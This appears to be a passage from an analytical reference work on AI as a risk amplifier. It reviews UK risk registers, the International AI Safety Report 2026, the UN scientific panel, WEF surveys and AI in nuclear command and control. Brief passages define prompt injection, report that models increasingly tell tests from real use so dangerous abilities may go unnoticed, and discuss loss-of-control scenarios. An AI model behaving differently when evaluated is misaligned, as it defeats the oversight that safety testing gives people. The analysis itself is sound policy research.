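It also links AI to two acute risks. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". The second is cyber attacks, which frontier AI could help attackers make more sophisticated.

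Willis and colleagues named nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as the catastrophic risks that AI amplifies. The British diagram does not link AI to a nuclear exchange between states, a natural pandemic or a failure of the power grid, and the entry does not mention loss of control. The diagram's links are only examples, so a missing link doesn't show that officials considered and dismissed it. But a hospital manager or a power company reading the entry would learn little about how AI might affect the worst events they plan for.

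The analysis is more useful where it treats several chronic risks together. The UK Government recommends that organisations pick a few, write a short scenario of how they might combine, and trace its effects up to 20 years ahead. In its example, attackers use AI to design better ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), while companies trying to hire more security staff can't find enough people with the right skills. Together, the two risks do more damage than either would alone, so an assessor who studied only AI would probably underestimate the harm.

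The entry also covers ways AI could reduce risk, such as by predicting hazards and helping people recover from disasters. Officials did not try to weigh these benefits against the harms, so the entry does not show whether the multiplier *k* for any acute risk is above or below 1.

### The July 2026 register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. The new risks include a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and two risks to data infrastructure, one from a cyber attack and one from other kinds of disruption. Officials also added cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems, and interference in democracy. Presenting the changes to Parliament, the minister Darren Jones said that AI offered large benefits but also gave criminals new ways to carry out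 cyber attacks, Defence Online reported.

AI is not the hazard in any of these entries. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, make them faster and let less skilled people attempt them. The government says it continues to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register, but the guide includes no figure for its effect on any of them.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that officials put the chance of a serious cyber attack on data infrastructure at 5–25% over two years, with a moderate impact, and gave an attack on water infrastructure the same scores. In the water scenario, an intruder gets into the control systems of one water company and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery could take months. If AI let the same intruder attack several companies at once, several times as many people could lose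 their water supply. Officials would then need to rewrite the scenario, because a higher likelihood score would not reflect the greater impact.

The most important change for AI is that the officials responsible for a risk must now show, at every update, how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". These officials must therefore consider AI for each hazard, which could prevent the problem described earlier, where a factor affects many hazards but nobody plans for it.

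However, the guide does not explain how this evidence should change a score. One department might raise a likelihood because of AI while another mentions AI only in a background paragraph. Departments might also differ on what AI systems will be able to do in two or five years. The rule would work better if they started from the same forecast of AI capabilities and stated separately how much of each score they attributed to AI.

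### A doubled risk in the same cell

Even if a department found a large effect from AI, the public matrix might not show it. Officials put the chance of their pandemic scenario at 5–25% over five years and rate its impact as catastrophic. In a hypothetical case where AI doubled the true chance from 7% to 14%, the pandemic would stay in the same cell of the matrix, because both figures are within that range.

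If the five-year chance stayed at 7%, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 30 years would be 1 − 0.93⁶, or about 35%. If it stayed at 14%, the chance would be 1 − 0.86⁶, or about 60%.

Each likelihood band from 0.2% upwards runs from its lower limit to five times that limit, so whether AI's effect on a risk changes its position in the matrix depends heavily on where in its band the risk starts. If the pandemic's likelihood were 7%, AI would have to multiply it by more than three and a half to move the pandemic into the top band. If it were 24%, an increase of about a twentieth of that figure would be enough.

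Greater severity wouldn't appear either, because the pandemic already has the highest impact score. If AI doubled both the chance of the pandemic and the number of deaths, expected deaths would quadruple, but the pandemic would stay in the same cell.

The matrix can also hide changes in other ways. For the most sensitive risks, officials plot one point at the average score of several scenarios. If a group contained five scenarios and AI raised one of them from 3 to 4, the average would rise by only 0.2. The register also has separate entries for pandemics, accidental releases from laboratories and attacks with biological weapons, so an AI model that made dangerous biology easier might raise all three scores slightly but none enough to notice.

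The published scores show only the combined effect of everything that has changed. Officials placed the nuclear miscalculation scenario in the 5–25% band in 2025 and in the 1–5% band in 2026. The guide gives no reason for the change, so readers cannot tell whether officials considered military uses of AI and found them unimportant, or thought they raised the risk but something else lowered it by more.

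Officials have good reason to use wide bands, because they compare pandemics with floods, bank failures and terrorist attacks, and the evidence rarely lets them confidently distinguish 7% from 14%. The public pages for individual risks show this uncertainty as lines around each point. Officials estimate a percentage before converting it to a score, so the classified assessment may record changes that the matrix doesn't show. They could still publish a short note with each risk on whether AI is raising or lowering it, which would not require more precision than they have.

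### The 2023 forecast in hindsight

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025* claimed that AI was more likely to amplify risks than to create new ones. Officials also made narrower forecasts, using a scale on which, for example, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance. These judgements can be checked now that the period they cover has ended, which is rare for official assessments of AI as an amplifier.

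| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Stated likelihood | How it turned out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps less skilled attackers to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | Plausible, but officials were less definite in 2025 |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Probably not, if "fully" means that people make none of the decisions |
| Freely available models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen |
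| Physical supply chains still hinder the use of AI in sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | No known counterexample, though such attacks are rare anyway |

The forecast on hacking was weak. Events with a 25–35% chance happen fairly often, so officials would not have been clearly wrong if full automation had arrived. The word "fully" also excludes a campaign in which software does most of the work while a person picks the targets and approves the main steps, although the difference would hardly matter to a hospital under attack.

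The forecast about less skilled attackers was much bolder, but the government later became more cautious. In 2023 officials thought that AI would "almost certainly" enable such people to carry out attacks they could not have managed before. In the July 2025 analysis, they wrote only that easier access to AI "could" empower them. If the earlier forecast had clearly come true, the later analysis would probably have described it as a fact and cited cases.

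The general claim is harder to check because officials gave no baseline for the risks that AI would amplify and no test for what would count as a new one. "More likely to amplify" would be true even if AI created new risks too, as long as amplification was more common. Officials also listed weaknesses that could not exist without AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model reads and so takes control of its output. One could call this a new risk or a new way to commit computer crime, which is an old risk, and whether the forecast was right depends largely on that choice.

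The forecast nevertheless seems broadly correct about the main harms up to 2025. Fraud, cyber attacks, disinformation and child abuse images all existed before generative AI, and they made up most of the government's list of AI misuse in July 2025. The forecast also deserves credit for warning that unexpected threats would almost certainly emerge, although such a general warning was very unlikely to be wrong.

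There is much less evidence for the prediction that AI would "increase sharply" the speed and scale of some threats. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre classed nearly half of the incidents it handled in the year to autumn 2025 as nationally significant, a record, according to Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025). This is consistent with the prediction, but more aggressive foreign states, greater dependence on computers or a change in which incidents reached the centre could also have produced it. To estimate *k* for cyber attacks, analysts would need to know how many attackers used AI and what they could have done without it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of model capabilities, covered in the section on infrastructure, address part of that question.

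### Loss of control and the science department's register

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the reply to Iqbal Mohamed described earlier, Jarvis (2026) neither promised to add loss-of-control scenarios to the next register nor ruled it out. He also disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register, which he said includes loss-of-control scenarios and covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to national security, defence, the economy and society.

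The answer shows that at least one department considers loss of control serious enough to list. The 2023 register mentioned a government commitment to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks, and the department's register seems to fit that plan. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios or say how likely officials think they are, who would respond, or whether emergency planners outside the department can see them. The guide to the July 2026 edition, published less than five months later, still classes AI as a chronic risk and does not mention loss of control.

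The government could defend this arrangement by pointing out that officials choose a representative set of risks, instead of listing every one, so that planners can prepare for common consequences whatever the cause. Congress required a similar approach for the US annex.

Such plans would cover the consequences of a loss of control but not the cause. Engineers repairing an ordinary power fault do not expect it to spread or adapt while they work. Someone would also have to find the AI system, decide whether to disconnect the computers running it, and persuade companies in other countries to do the same. The plans for a cyber attack probably come closest, but they assume a human attacker whose intentions the intelligence agencies can study.

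Loss of control would also be awkward to score with the register's current method. If no person intended the harm, officials would presumably treat it as an accident and assess it over five years, rather than the two years they use for malicious threats. In 2023 they said they could assess non-malicious risks with confidence over the longer period. That is reasonable for floods, which have long records, but AI systems change at least as fast as malicious threats do. The analysts' usual questions about intent, capability and vulnerability would partly fit an AI system that pursued its own goals, but there is no agreed way to assess such a system's intent. These difficulties justify a wide range and a low confidence rating more than they justify having no public scenario. A later section considers whether loss of control is a hazard in its own right or another form of amplification.

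### Criticism of the method and the government's replies

Many of these problems affect the whole register. A House of Lords committee on extreme risks examined the government's risk assessment and planning in 2021, and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment's method. The government mentioned both in 2023, when it announced the results of what it called the most substantial review since the assessment began.

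In response, officials extended the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. They also began scoring damage to the government's ability to deliver services, which the COVID-19 pandemic had shown to be important, and published much more of the classified assessment. The longer period helps reveal rare events, but it is still short for assessing AI. Willis and colleagues were asked to look 30 years ahead, and a danger that grows slowly could stay in the lowest band of a five-year assessment until it was close.

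The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out principles for national risk assessment, which include exploring how risks depend on one another, considering a range of scenarios, focusing on impact and reviewing risks when needed. The government has made the most progress on reviewing risks, by replacing a single large update with continuous reassessment. It has made some progress on how risks depend on one another, through the maps of chronic risks and the new rule about evidence. But the main public matrix still plots each risk as a separate point, so it doesn't show that a power failure would also cut off water and communications.

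Progress on scenarios has been slower, and the pandemic entry shows why this matters. The register had identified pandemics as a leading risk for years before COVID-19, but officials had based the scenario on a disease like influenza, assuming that the plan would also work for most other infections that spread through the air. This left the country prepared for a different disease from the one it faced, and in 2023 officials adopted a more general scenario. The same could happen with AI if officials planned only for criminals with better tools and the first serious emergency came from a fault in a widely used system.

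The public inquiry into COVID-19 also recommended a better approach to risk assessment. In June 2025 the UK Government replied that it had already made extensive reforms but needed to go further.

The definition of a reasonable worst case poses a more difficult problem. Officials exclude highly unlikely extremes to keep planning in proportion, since no country can prepare fully for everything. But whether AI could contribute to a global catastrophe is mostly a question about those extremes. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population might be unlikely enough to be excluded, and it might still be excluded if AI made it ten times more likely.

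The scores can also be badly wrong, even for familiar systems. Officials gave the failure of water infrastructure the lowest impact score, 1, in 2023 and 2025, then raised it to the highest, 5, in 2026 because further analysis had found much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. The published scale for deaths runs from fewer than ten at 1 to more than 1,000 at 5. The revision came from closer study of how hospitals, schools and care homes depend on water networks, which engineers have run for well over a century. Officials have had far less time to study how these services depend on AI.

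## International reports: evidence reviews and surveys of perceived risk

American and British officials assess risks so that their own agencies can prepare for them. International bodies are not responsible for protecting hospitals or power stations, so they can ask more general questions. Some review published research to establish what researchers know about AI. Others survey experts and people in influential positions about which dangers worry them most, so their results measure perceived risk.

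### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The most detailed of the evidence reviews is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the series that followed the 2023 summit. It assesses general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. It came out in February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

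Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and an expert panel advises it. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) each nominated one member. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities. Several American AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the text.

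A team of more than 30 people writes the chapters, and outside specialists read early drafts. The panel of nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. As a result, no government could veto a finding it disliked, but none has committed itself to the findings either. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio, who has final responsibility for it.

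### How the writers weigh evidence

Bengio and colleagues considered research published before December 2025. They describe the strength of the evidence in words, and each section on a risk lists what researchers still don't know. There is strong empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in computer security, while the evidence for risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The writers warn that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or severe.

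The reports are especially cautious about tests of AI systems. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, and a high score on programming problems doesn't show that the model can build working software. In one study, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. People's impressions are therefore poor evidence of uplift, the measured gain in what a person can accomplish with AI compared with other tools.

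Tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. An assessor estimating the multiplier *k* from test results could therefore overestimate or underestimate it, and running more similar tests wouldn't necessarily cancel out these errors.

The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. Its stated aim is to inform governments that face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This neutrality probably makes it easier for governments with very different approaches to AI, such as those of China and the EU's member states, to nominate experts to the same panel.

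Describing a measure can be hard to distinguish from recommending it. One heading in the review's summary states that layering several approaches makes risk management more robust. IISD, a research institute that reports on sustainable development, wrote that the review "recommends layering multiple approaches".

### Which of the risks are amplifier claims

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use means that someone deliberately causes harm with AI, and a malfunction means that a system fails or behaves unexpectedly. They use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread use across society, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. None of these categories corresponds exactly to risk amplification, so the table applies this reference's definition of a risk amplifier to the eight risks that Bengio and colleagues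 cover.

| Risk | Main finding | Is it an amplifier claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Malicious use:** criminal content | Many documented cases, but little systematic data on how common they are | Yes, for fraud, blackmail and abuse |
| **Malicious use:** influence and manipulation | As persuasive as human writing in experiments; real use not yet widespread | Yes, for propaganda and for disasters in which people need to trust official advice |
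| **Malicious use:** cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Yes |
| **Malicious use:** biological and chemical weapons | Developers could not rule out that some new models would help novices | Yes, if the help is real |
| **Malfunction:** unreliable systems | Failure rates still too high for many high-stakes uses | Sometimes, depending on what the system controls |
| **Malfunction:** loss of control | Systems available in 2025 lacked the necessary abilities | No, if the AI system causes the harm itself |
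| **Systemic:** labour markets | No effect on overall employment; some decline in demand for early-career workers | No, because AI is the direct cause |
| **Systemic:** human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking | Mostly no, though people who trust AI too much may respond badly to an emergency |

All four kinds of malicious use fit the definition of an amplifier because a person supplies the intention and the crime existed before AI. The review's other four risks fit it less well. An official who described AI only as an amplifier would leave out job losses, weaker critical thinking, and loss of control, which is the most debated risk in the review.

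Even for cyberattacks, where there is good evidence that attackers use AI, the findings don't show how much AI adds. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That figure measures the agent's ability but doesn't compare it with that of attackers who lack AI. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software before anyone attacks it. Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, so they have not established that the net multiplier is above 1.

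The review by Bengio's team overlaps little with the US assessment. Its only section on a catastrophic risk that Willis and colleagues said AI amplifies is the one on biological weapons, which could cause a pandemic. It has no section on nuclear war or climate change. It does have a section on helping society absorb and recover from harm, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure, whereas Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI.

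### Four scenarios for 2030

The size of any amplifying effect depends partly on how capable AI becomes. The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues on four scenarios, all of which they consider plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
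| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Five decades of steady growth in computing power |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

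The scenarios have no probabilities, and they differ so much that a single forecast of AI's effect on other risks would mean little. An attacker would still need to check most of the system's output in the first scenario, but might have something close to a team of skilled remote workers in the last.

The review does give probabilities for a related question: whether AI developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a small study, the median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records.

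According to a summary box in the review, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text puts the increase at roughly 3,000-fold if current trends continue. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 over three years and 3,125 over five, so the two figures seem to have different starting points. The difference is large enough to affect plans based on only one of them.

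At least one forecast in the review was soon out of date. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The best score reached 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). That figure covers the first three tiers of the test and may not exactly match the problems in the forecast, but the harder tiers should have made a high score less likely. Progress in the first half of 2026 therefore fits the two faster scenarios better than the two slower ones, at least in mathematics. Progress could still plateau, and skill at mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over to work in a laboratory or control room.

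### The United Nations scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established this panel in August 2025, and its 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. UN News (2026) described their role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel is to publish an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It released its preliminary report in July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva to discuss international approaches to AI.

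In its section on security, the panel wrote that AI can enable harmful operations, become a target of attack and "amplify existing threats". It also warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gave no probability. On biological weapons, the panel found that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

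The United Nations panel had more recent evidence on computer security than Bengio's team. In one standard test, an AI agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best systems succeeded in 83.1% of tasks in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, then 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. The immediate effect was to make the browser safer, but an attacker with a similar model could have searched for the same flaws, and many organisations are slower to repair their software than the developers of a major browser.

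The panel's most distinctive argument is that poorer countries, which build little AI themselves, are more exposed because they rely on foreign software and have less capacity to limit the damage. The same AI system could therefore have a larger effect in one country than in another, which a single global value of *k* would hide. For example, machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. If health workers relied on such a translation during an outbreak, AI would weaken the response.

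The panel's agreement with Bengio's team shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and at least two other members were senior advisers to his review. The panel's preliminary report also cites that review for several claims, including those about deceptive AI and the limits of safety testing.

### Disputes over scope and consensus

Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition from that of the first, concentrating on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Readers who want a complete account of AI's effects on society could reasonably object that these harms are easier to demonstrate than some of the risks that remain. Slow environmental damage also matters to anyone studying how AI might worsen climate change.

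Bengio replies that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower review complements the work of the UN panel. This is a good answer for the subjects the review dropped, because the UN panel covers discrimination, privacy and the environment, and plans a separate brief on AI and the environment.

The two main scientific reviews are less useful for assessing military uses of AI. The General Assembly limited the United Nations panel to non-military uses, so the panel left out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Neither review has a section on nuclear war, although some published estimates put its baseline risk very high, which makes it one of the cases in which amplification could matter most. A government that relied on these reviews would need a separate assessment of military uses, probably from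 people with access to classified information.

Another objection is that a text with so many contributors may hide how much they disagree. The phrase "experts disagree" could describe an even split or one dissenter in a hundred. Contributors to the 2025 edition, which the UK Government published, admitted they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major" about AI's capabilities and risks. Some thought severe dangers to public safety could be only a few years away, while others thought such risks were decades off. The contributors defended publishing jointly as a way to improve shared understanding and move towards consensus.

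That defence is convincing as long as readers don't assume that a jointly written text reflects a shared opinion. The UN panel similarly describes its report as "a broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Both groups could show their disagreements more clearly by polling their members on the main questions and publishing the spread of answers. The forecasts of 20% and 8% are a useful model because they show how much people differ.

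### What the World Economic Forum asks

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, surveys experts on which risks they consider most serious. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on answers from more than 1,300 experts in universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. The survey ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025 and listed 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

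Respondents chose the single risk they thought most likely to cause a serious global crisis in 2026. For the next two and ten years, they instead estimated each risk's "likely impact (severity)", the wording used in a World Economic Forum chart.

| Period | What respondents did | Rank of adverse outcomes of AI | Top risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | Chose one risk | 8th, chosen by 4% | Geoeconomic confrontation, chosen by 18% |
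| Two years, to 2028 | Rated severity | 30th | Geoeconomic confrontation |
| Ten years, to 2036 | Rated severity | 5th | Extreme weather |

(Geoeconomic confrontation means the use of sanctions, trade restrictions and similar measures as weapons.)

AI rose further in the rankings between the two-year and ten-year outlooks than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation fits the idea of AI as an amplifier well. Someone who worries about AI-made propaganda might give a high rating to misinformation, which ranked second in the two-year outlook, and a low one to AI itself. A list of separate risks gives respondents no clear way to report a factor that contributes to several of them.

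AI ranked 8th for the current year, so the time horizon alone can't explain the results. The difference between the questions probably explains more. When everyone chooses one risk, a small group with strong fears about a risk can lift it into the top ten. AI ranked 8th with 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, and the risks in 9th and 10th place had 3% each. When everyone rates every risk, the other 96% also affect AI's ranking.

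The World Economic Forum also asks respondents what each risk might lead to, and uses their answers to map how one crisis could set off others. In 2026, respondents saw inequality as the most connected risk, closely followed by an economic downturn. This map suits an amplifier better than a ranking does, because it includes the connections through which the amplifier acts. But a link on the map shows only that respondents believe one risk could contribute to another, not how much more likely the second risk becomes, which is what *k* measures.

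### Why a severity ranking is not a probability

A risk can be severe without being likely. An event with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of damage is far more severe than one with a 90% chance of causing 10 units, although their expected damage is almost the same, at 10 and 9 units. AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking is therefore compatible with almost any probability of an AI catastrophe. The 4% in the question about 2026 is the share of people who put AI ahead of the other 32 risks, not the probability of a crisis.

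The Forum's wording makes the severity ratings harder to interpret, because "likely impact" could mean the damage if the event happens or that damage weighted by the event's probability. Respondents ranked infectious diseases only 27th over a two-year horizon. They would probably have ranked them much higher so soon after COVID-19 if they had considered only how bad a severe outbreak would be. The UK register avoids this ambiguity by scoring impact and likelihood separately.

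Ranks also don't show how far apart risks are, and a risk's rank can change for reasons unrelated to that risk. In the ten-year ranking, adverse outcomes of AI rose from 6th place to 5th and misinformation from 5th to 4th, while natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th. That fall alone would account for both rises, even if nobody had become more worried about AI. AI's jump between the two-year and ten-year rankings is better evidence of real concern, because the World Economic Forum found that AI's severity score also had one of the largest increases.

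The survey comes closest to a probability in its question about the overall outlook. Half of respondents expected a "turbulent" or "stormy" world over the next two years, and 57% expected one over the next ten. The Forum defines "turbulent" partly as an elevated risk of global catastrophes, and "stormy" as such catastrophes looming. These are verbal categories, and respondents could differ on what separates an "elevated" risk from the "moderate" risk the Forum uses to define the calmer "unsettled" outlook. A government could use the results to see which dangers worry influential people and where its own priorities differ from theirs. To quantify how much AI adds to a risk, it would have to ask respondents for the probability of a defined event by a given date, both with and without AI's contribution.

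## Nuclear war: what intelligence and defence assessments say about AI

The two main scientific reviews leave out nuclear war. Governments' views on how AI affects it are spread across the 2024 US assessment, intelligence reports to Congress and official promises about who may order a launch. None of these sources gives a figure for the effect, but together they describe several ways AI could affect the risk.

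Most of these ways involve nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a leader relies on to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides the US system into five functions. The table adds examples of how AI might help with each function and what might go wrong. These examples are illustrations, not known US programmes.

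| Function | What AI might do | What might go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force management | Predict which equipment needs repair | Weapons that officials think are ready do not work |
| Planning | Compare possible strikes | A plan depends on a false assumption that nobody notices |
| Situation monitoring | Combine data from satellites and radar | The system reports an attack that isn't happening |
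| Decision-making | Summarise events and suggest responses | A doubtful warning looks almost certain |
| Force direction | Send orders through damaged networks | The network transmits an order that nobody gave |

The United States is replacing much of this system. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) points out that scholars and policymakers have paid less attention to this work than to the new missiles, submarines and bombers. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says that the major military powers are rapidly moving AI from laboratories into working command systems.

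### A launch that nobody ordered

If a government let software turn a warning into a launch order, a fault could start a nuclear war without anyone choosing it. Willis and colleagues consider such an unintended launch the least likely way for AI to cause a nuclear war. A government would have to give the software that power, or connect it so closely to the launch network that an error could cause a launch. Leaders have little reason to do either, since they want to control their own weapons.

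The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch with Perimeter, a system built in the 1980s to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It could look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it still had contact with the high command. But as far as historians know, a small crew of officers would still have made the final decision to launch.

### A false warning that someone believes

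A person can also order a launch because a machine gives a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Department of Defense, argues that Petrov could overrule the computer because he understood how Oko worked and knew it could fail. It contrasts him with an official whose AI system gives a 94% probability of a launch through reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The official has no obvious grounds for doubting the figure, and its confident presentation encourages the official to act.

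Even an accurate system could produce a misleading figure of this kind. Suppose developers trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and false alarms. A score of 94% would then mean that the sensor data were about 16 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a false alarm (94 ÷ 6). To find the actual chance of an attack, the official would also have to consider how likely one was before the warning arrived.

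| Chance of an attack before the warning | Chance after a score of 94% |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 (a calm day) | 0.016% |
| 1% (a serious crisis) | 14% |
| 10% (war seems close) | 64% |
| 50% (the balance in the training data) | 94% |

If an AI warning system gives a score that indicates an attack, an official should assume on a calm day that the system has made a mistake, but when war seems close, the same score means an attack is more likely than not. Human judgement therefore protects least against false alarms in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and may have only minutes to decide. If their expectation is based on intelligence from another AI system, they may have no independent evidence.

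The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, raised a similar concern. Its science advisers thought that having a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must take part in the decision, might be necessary but not sufficient (NTI, 2025). That person also has to be willing to question the system, as Petrov did, because someone who simply trusts the screen would not help much.

### Fear of a disarming first strike

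Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Countries therefore hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could threaten that protection by helping an enemy search large amounts of satellite, radar and underwater sensor data for the missiles.

Small improvements in tracking could greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying all of a country's mobile launchers. If a hypothetical country had 12 launchers and the attacker had an independent 80% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 12 would be about 7% (0.8¹²). At 95% per launcher, the chance rises to 54%, and at 99% to 89%. The assumption of independence matters because one good hiding method might protect every launcher, or one breakthrough in tracking might expose them all.

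The attacker's AI doesn't need to work this well to make war more likely. Edward Geist, one of the two RAND researchers who later covered nuclear war for the 2024 assessment, said in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI might convince people that they would lose if they hesitated, which "could give them itchier trigger fingers". This could happen even with people still in control of the weapons.

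A country that feared an enemy could track and destroy its missiles could respond by building more of them, or by planning to launch them as soon as it detected an incoming strike. Launching early protects the missiles but leaves less time to check a warning. Better tracking by one country could therefore make another's false alarms more dangerous, even if the warning systems didn't change.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that China's growing arsenal has turned a nuclear order led by two countries into a more volatile one led by three. CNAS (2025) therefore examines how AI affects all three countries' forces. For example, if the United States got better at tracking Chinese launchers, Russia might worry about its own launchers.

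### Effects from outside the nuclear forces

Much of the AI relevant to nuclear risk would not be built for nuclear weapons. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the yearly public report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, predicts that uncrewed systems will make real-time surveillance and targeting possible for many militaries, especially when combined with commercial satellite images and AI. Tools that an army buys to find tanks might also find missile launchers.

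AI-assisted cyberattacks could have a similar effect on communications. Some military satellites and networks carry both ordinary and nuclear messages. If an attacker disabled one to gain an advantage in a conventional war, the other side might think that a nuclear strike was coming, even though the attacker had not intended to threaten its nuclear forces.

False information could also make a crisis harder to control. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a crisis in which synthetic videos spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. It argues that such videos can add to the danger even if they convince no one, because uncertainty alone can make caution look weak. A leader might know that a video of an attack was probably fake and still feel public pressure to respond.

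A ban on AI-controlled launches would not prevent these effects. Governments would have to address them through ordinary military policy, for example by separating nuclear from conventional communications and agreeing not to attack certain satellites.

### The Annual Threat Assessments

The table compares how the last three editions of the U.S. intelligence community's yearly public threat report cover these issues, starting with ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) and *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025).

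| Edition | Where AI appears | Main concerns about AI | Main nuclear concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | A passage on disruptive technology | Deepfakes, AI-made computer viruses, new chemical weapons | Growing arsenals and regional conflicts between nuclear states |
| 2025 | The chapters on China and Russia | China's plan to lead in AI by 2030; its military's likely use of language models for deception | China's nuclear expansion; a higher risk of nuclear war connected with Ukraine |
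| 2026 | A section of its own | Competition with China, use in targeting, human control | Escalation with Russia, conflict between India and Pakistan, new missiles |

The nuclear passages summarised in the table do not mention AI, and the 2026 edition does not connect AI with nuclear risk anywhere. Its section on AI comes close when it describes how armies have used the technology in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It also states that people must keep control of the machines and that careful engineering must address the risks of autonomy before wide deployment, but these warnings apply to military and intelligence uses in general.

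In 2024 analysts treated AI largely as a source of new tools for deception, repression and weapons development. In 2025 they treated it mainly as something rival states were using, and in 2026 as a technology that affects almost every other threat. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a "cross-cutting force" in the 2026 edition, which is close to the idea of a risk amplifier. The article also notes that this edition hardly mentions AI's role in disinformation or election interference, both prominent topics in 2024. The omission matters for nuclear risk too, because fake evidence could mislead leaders or the public in a crisis.

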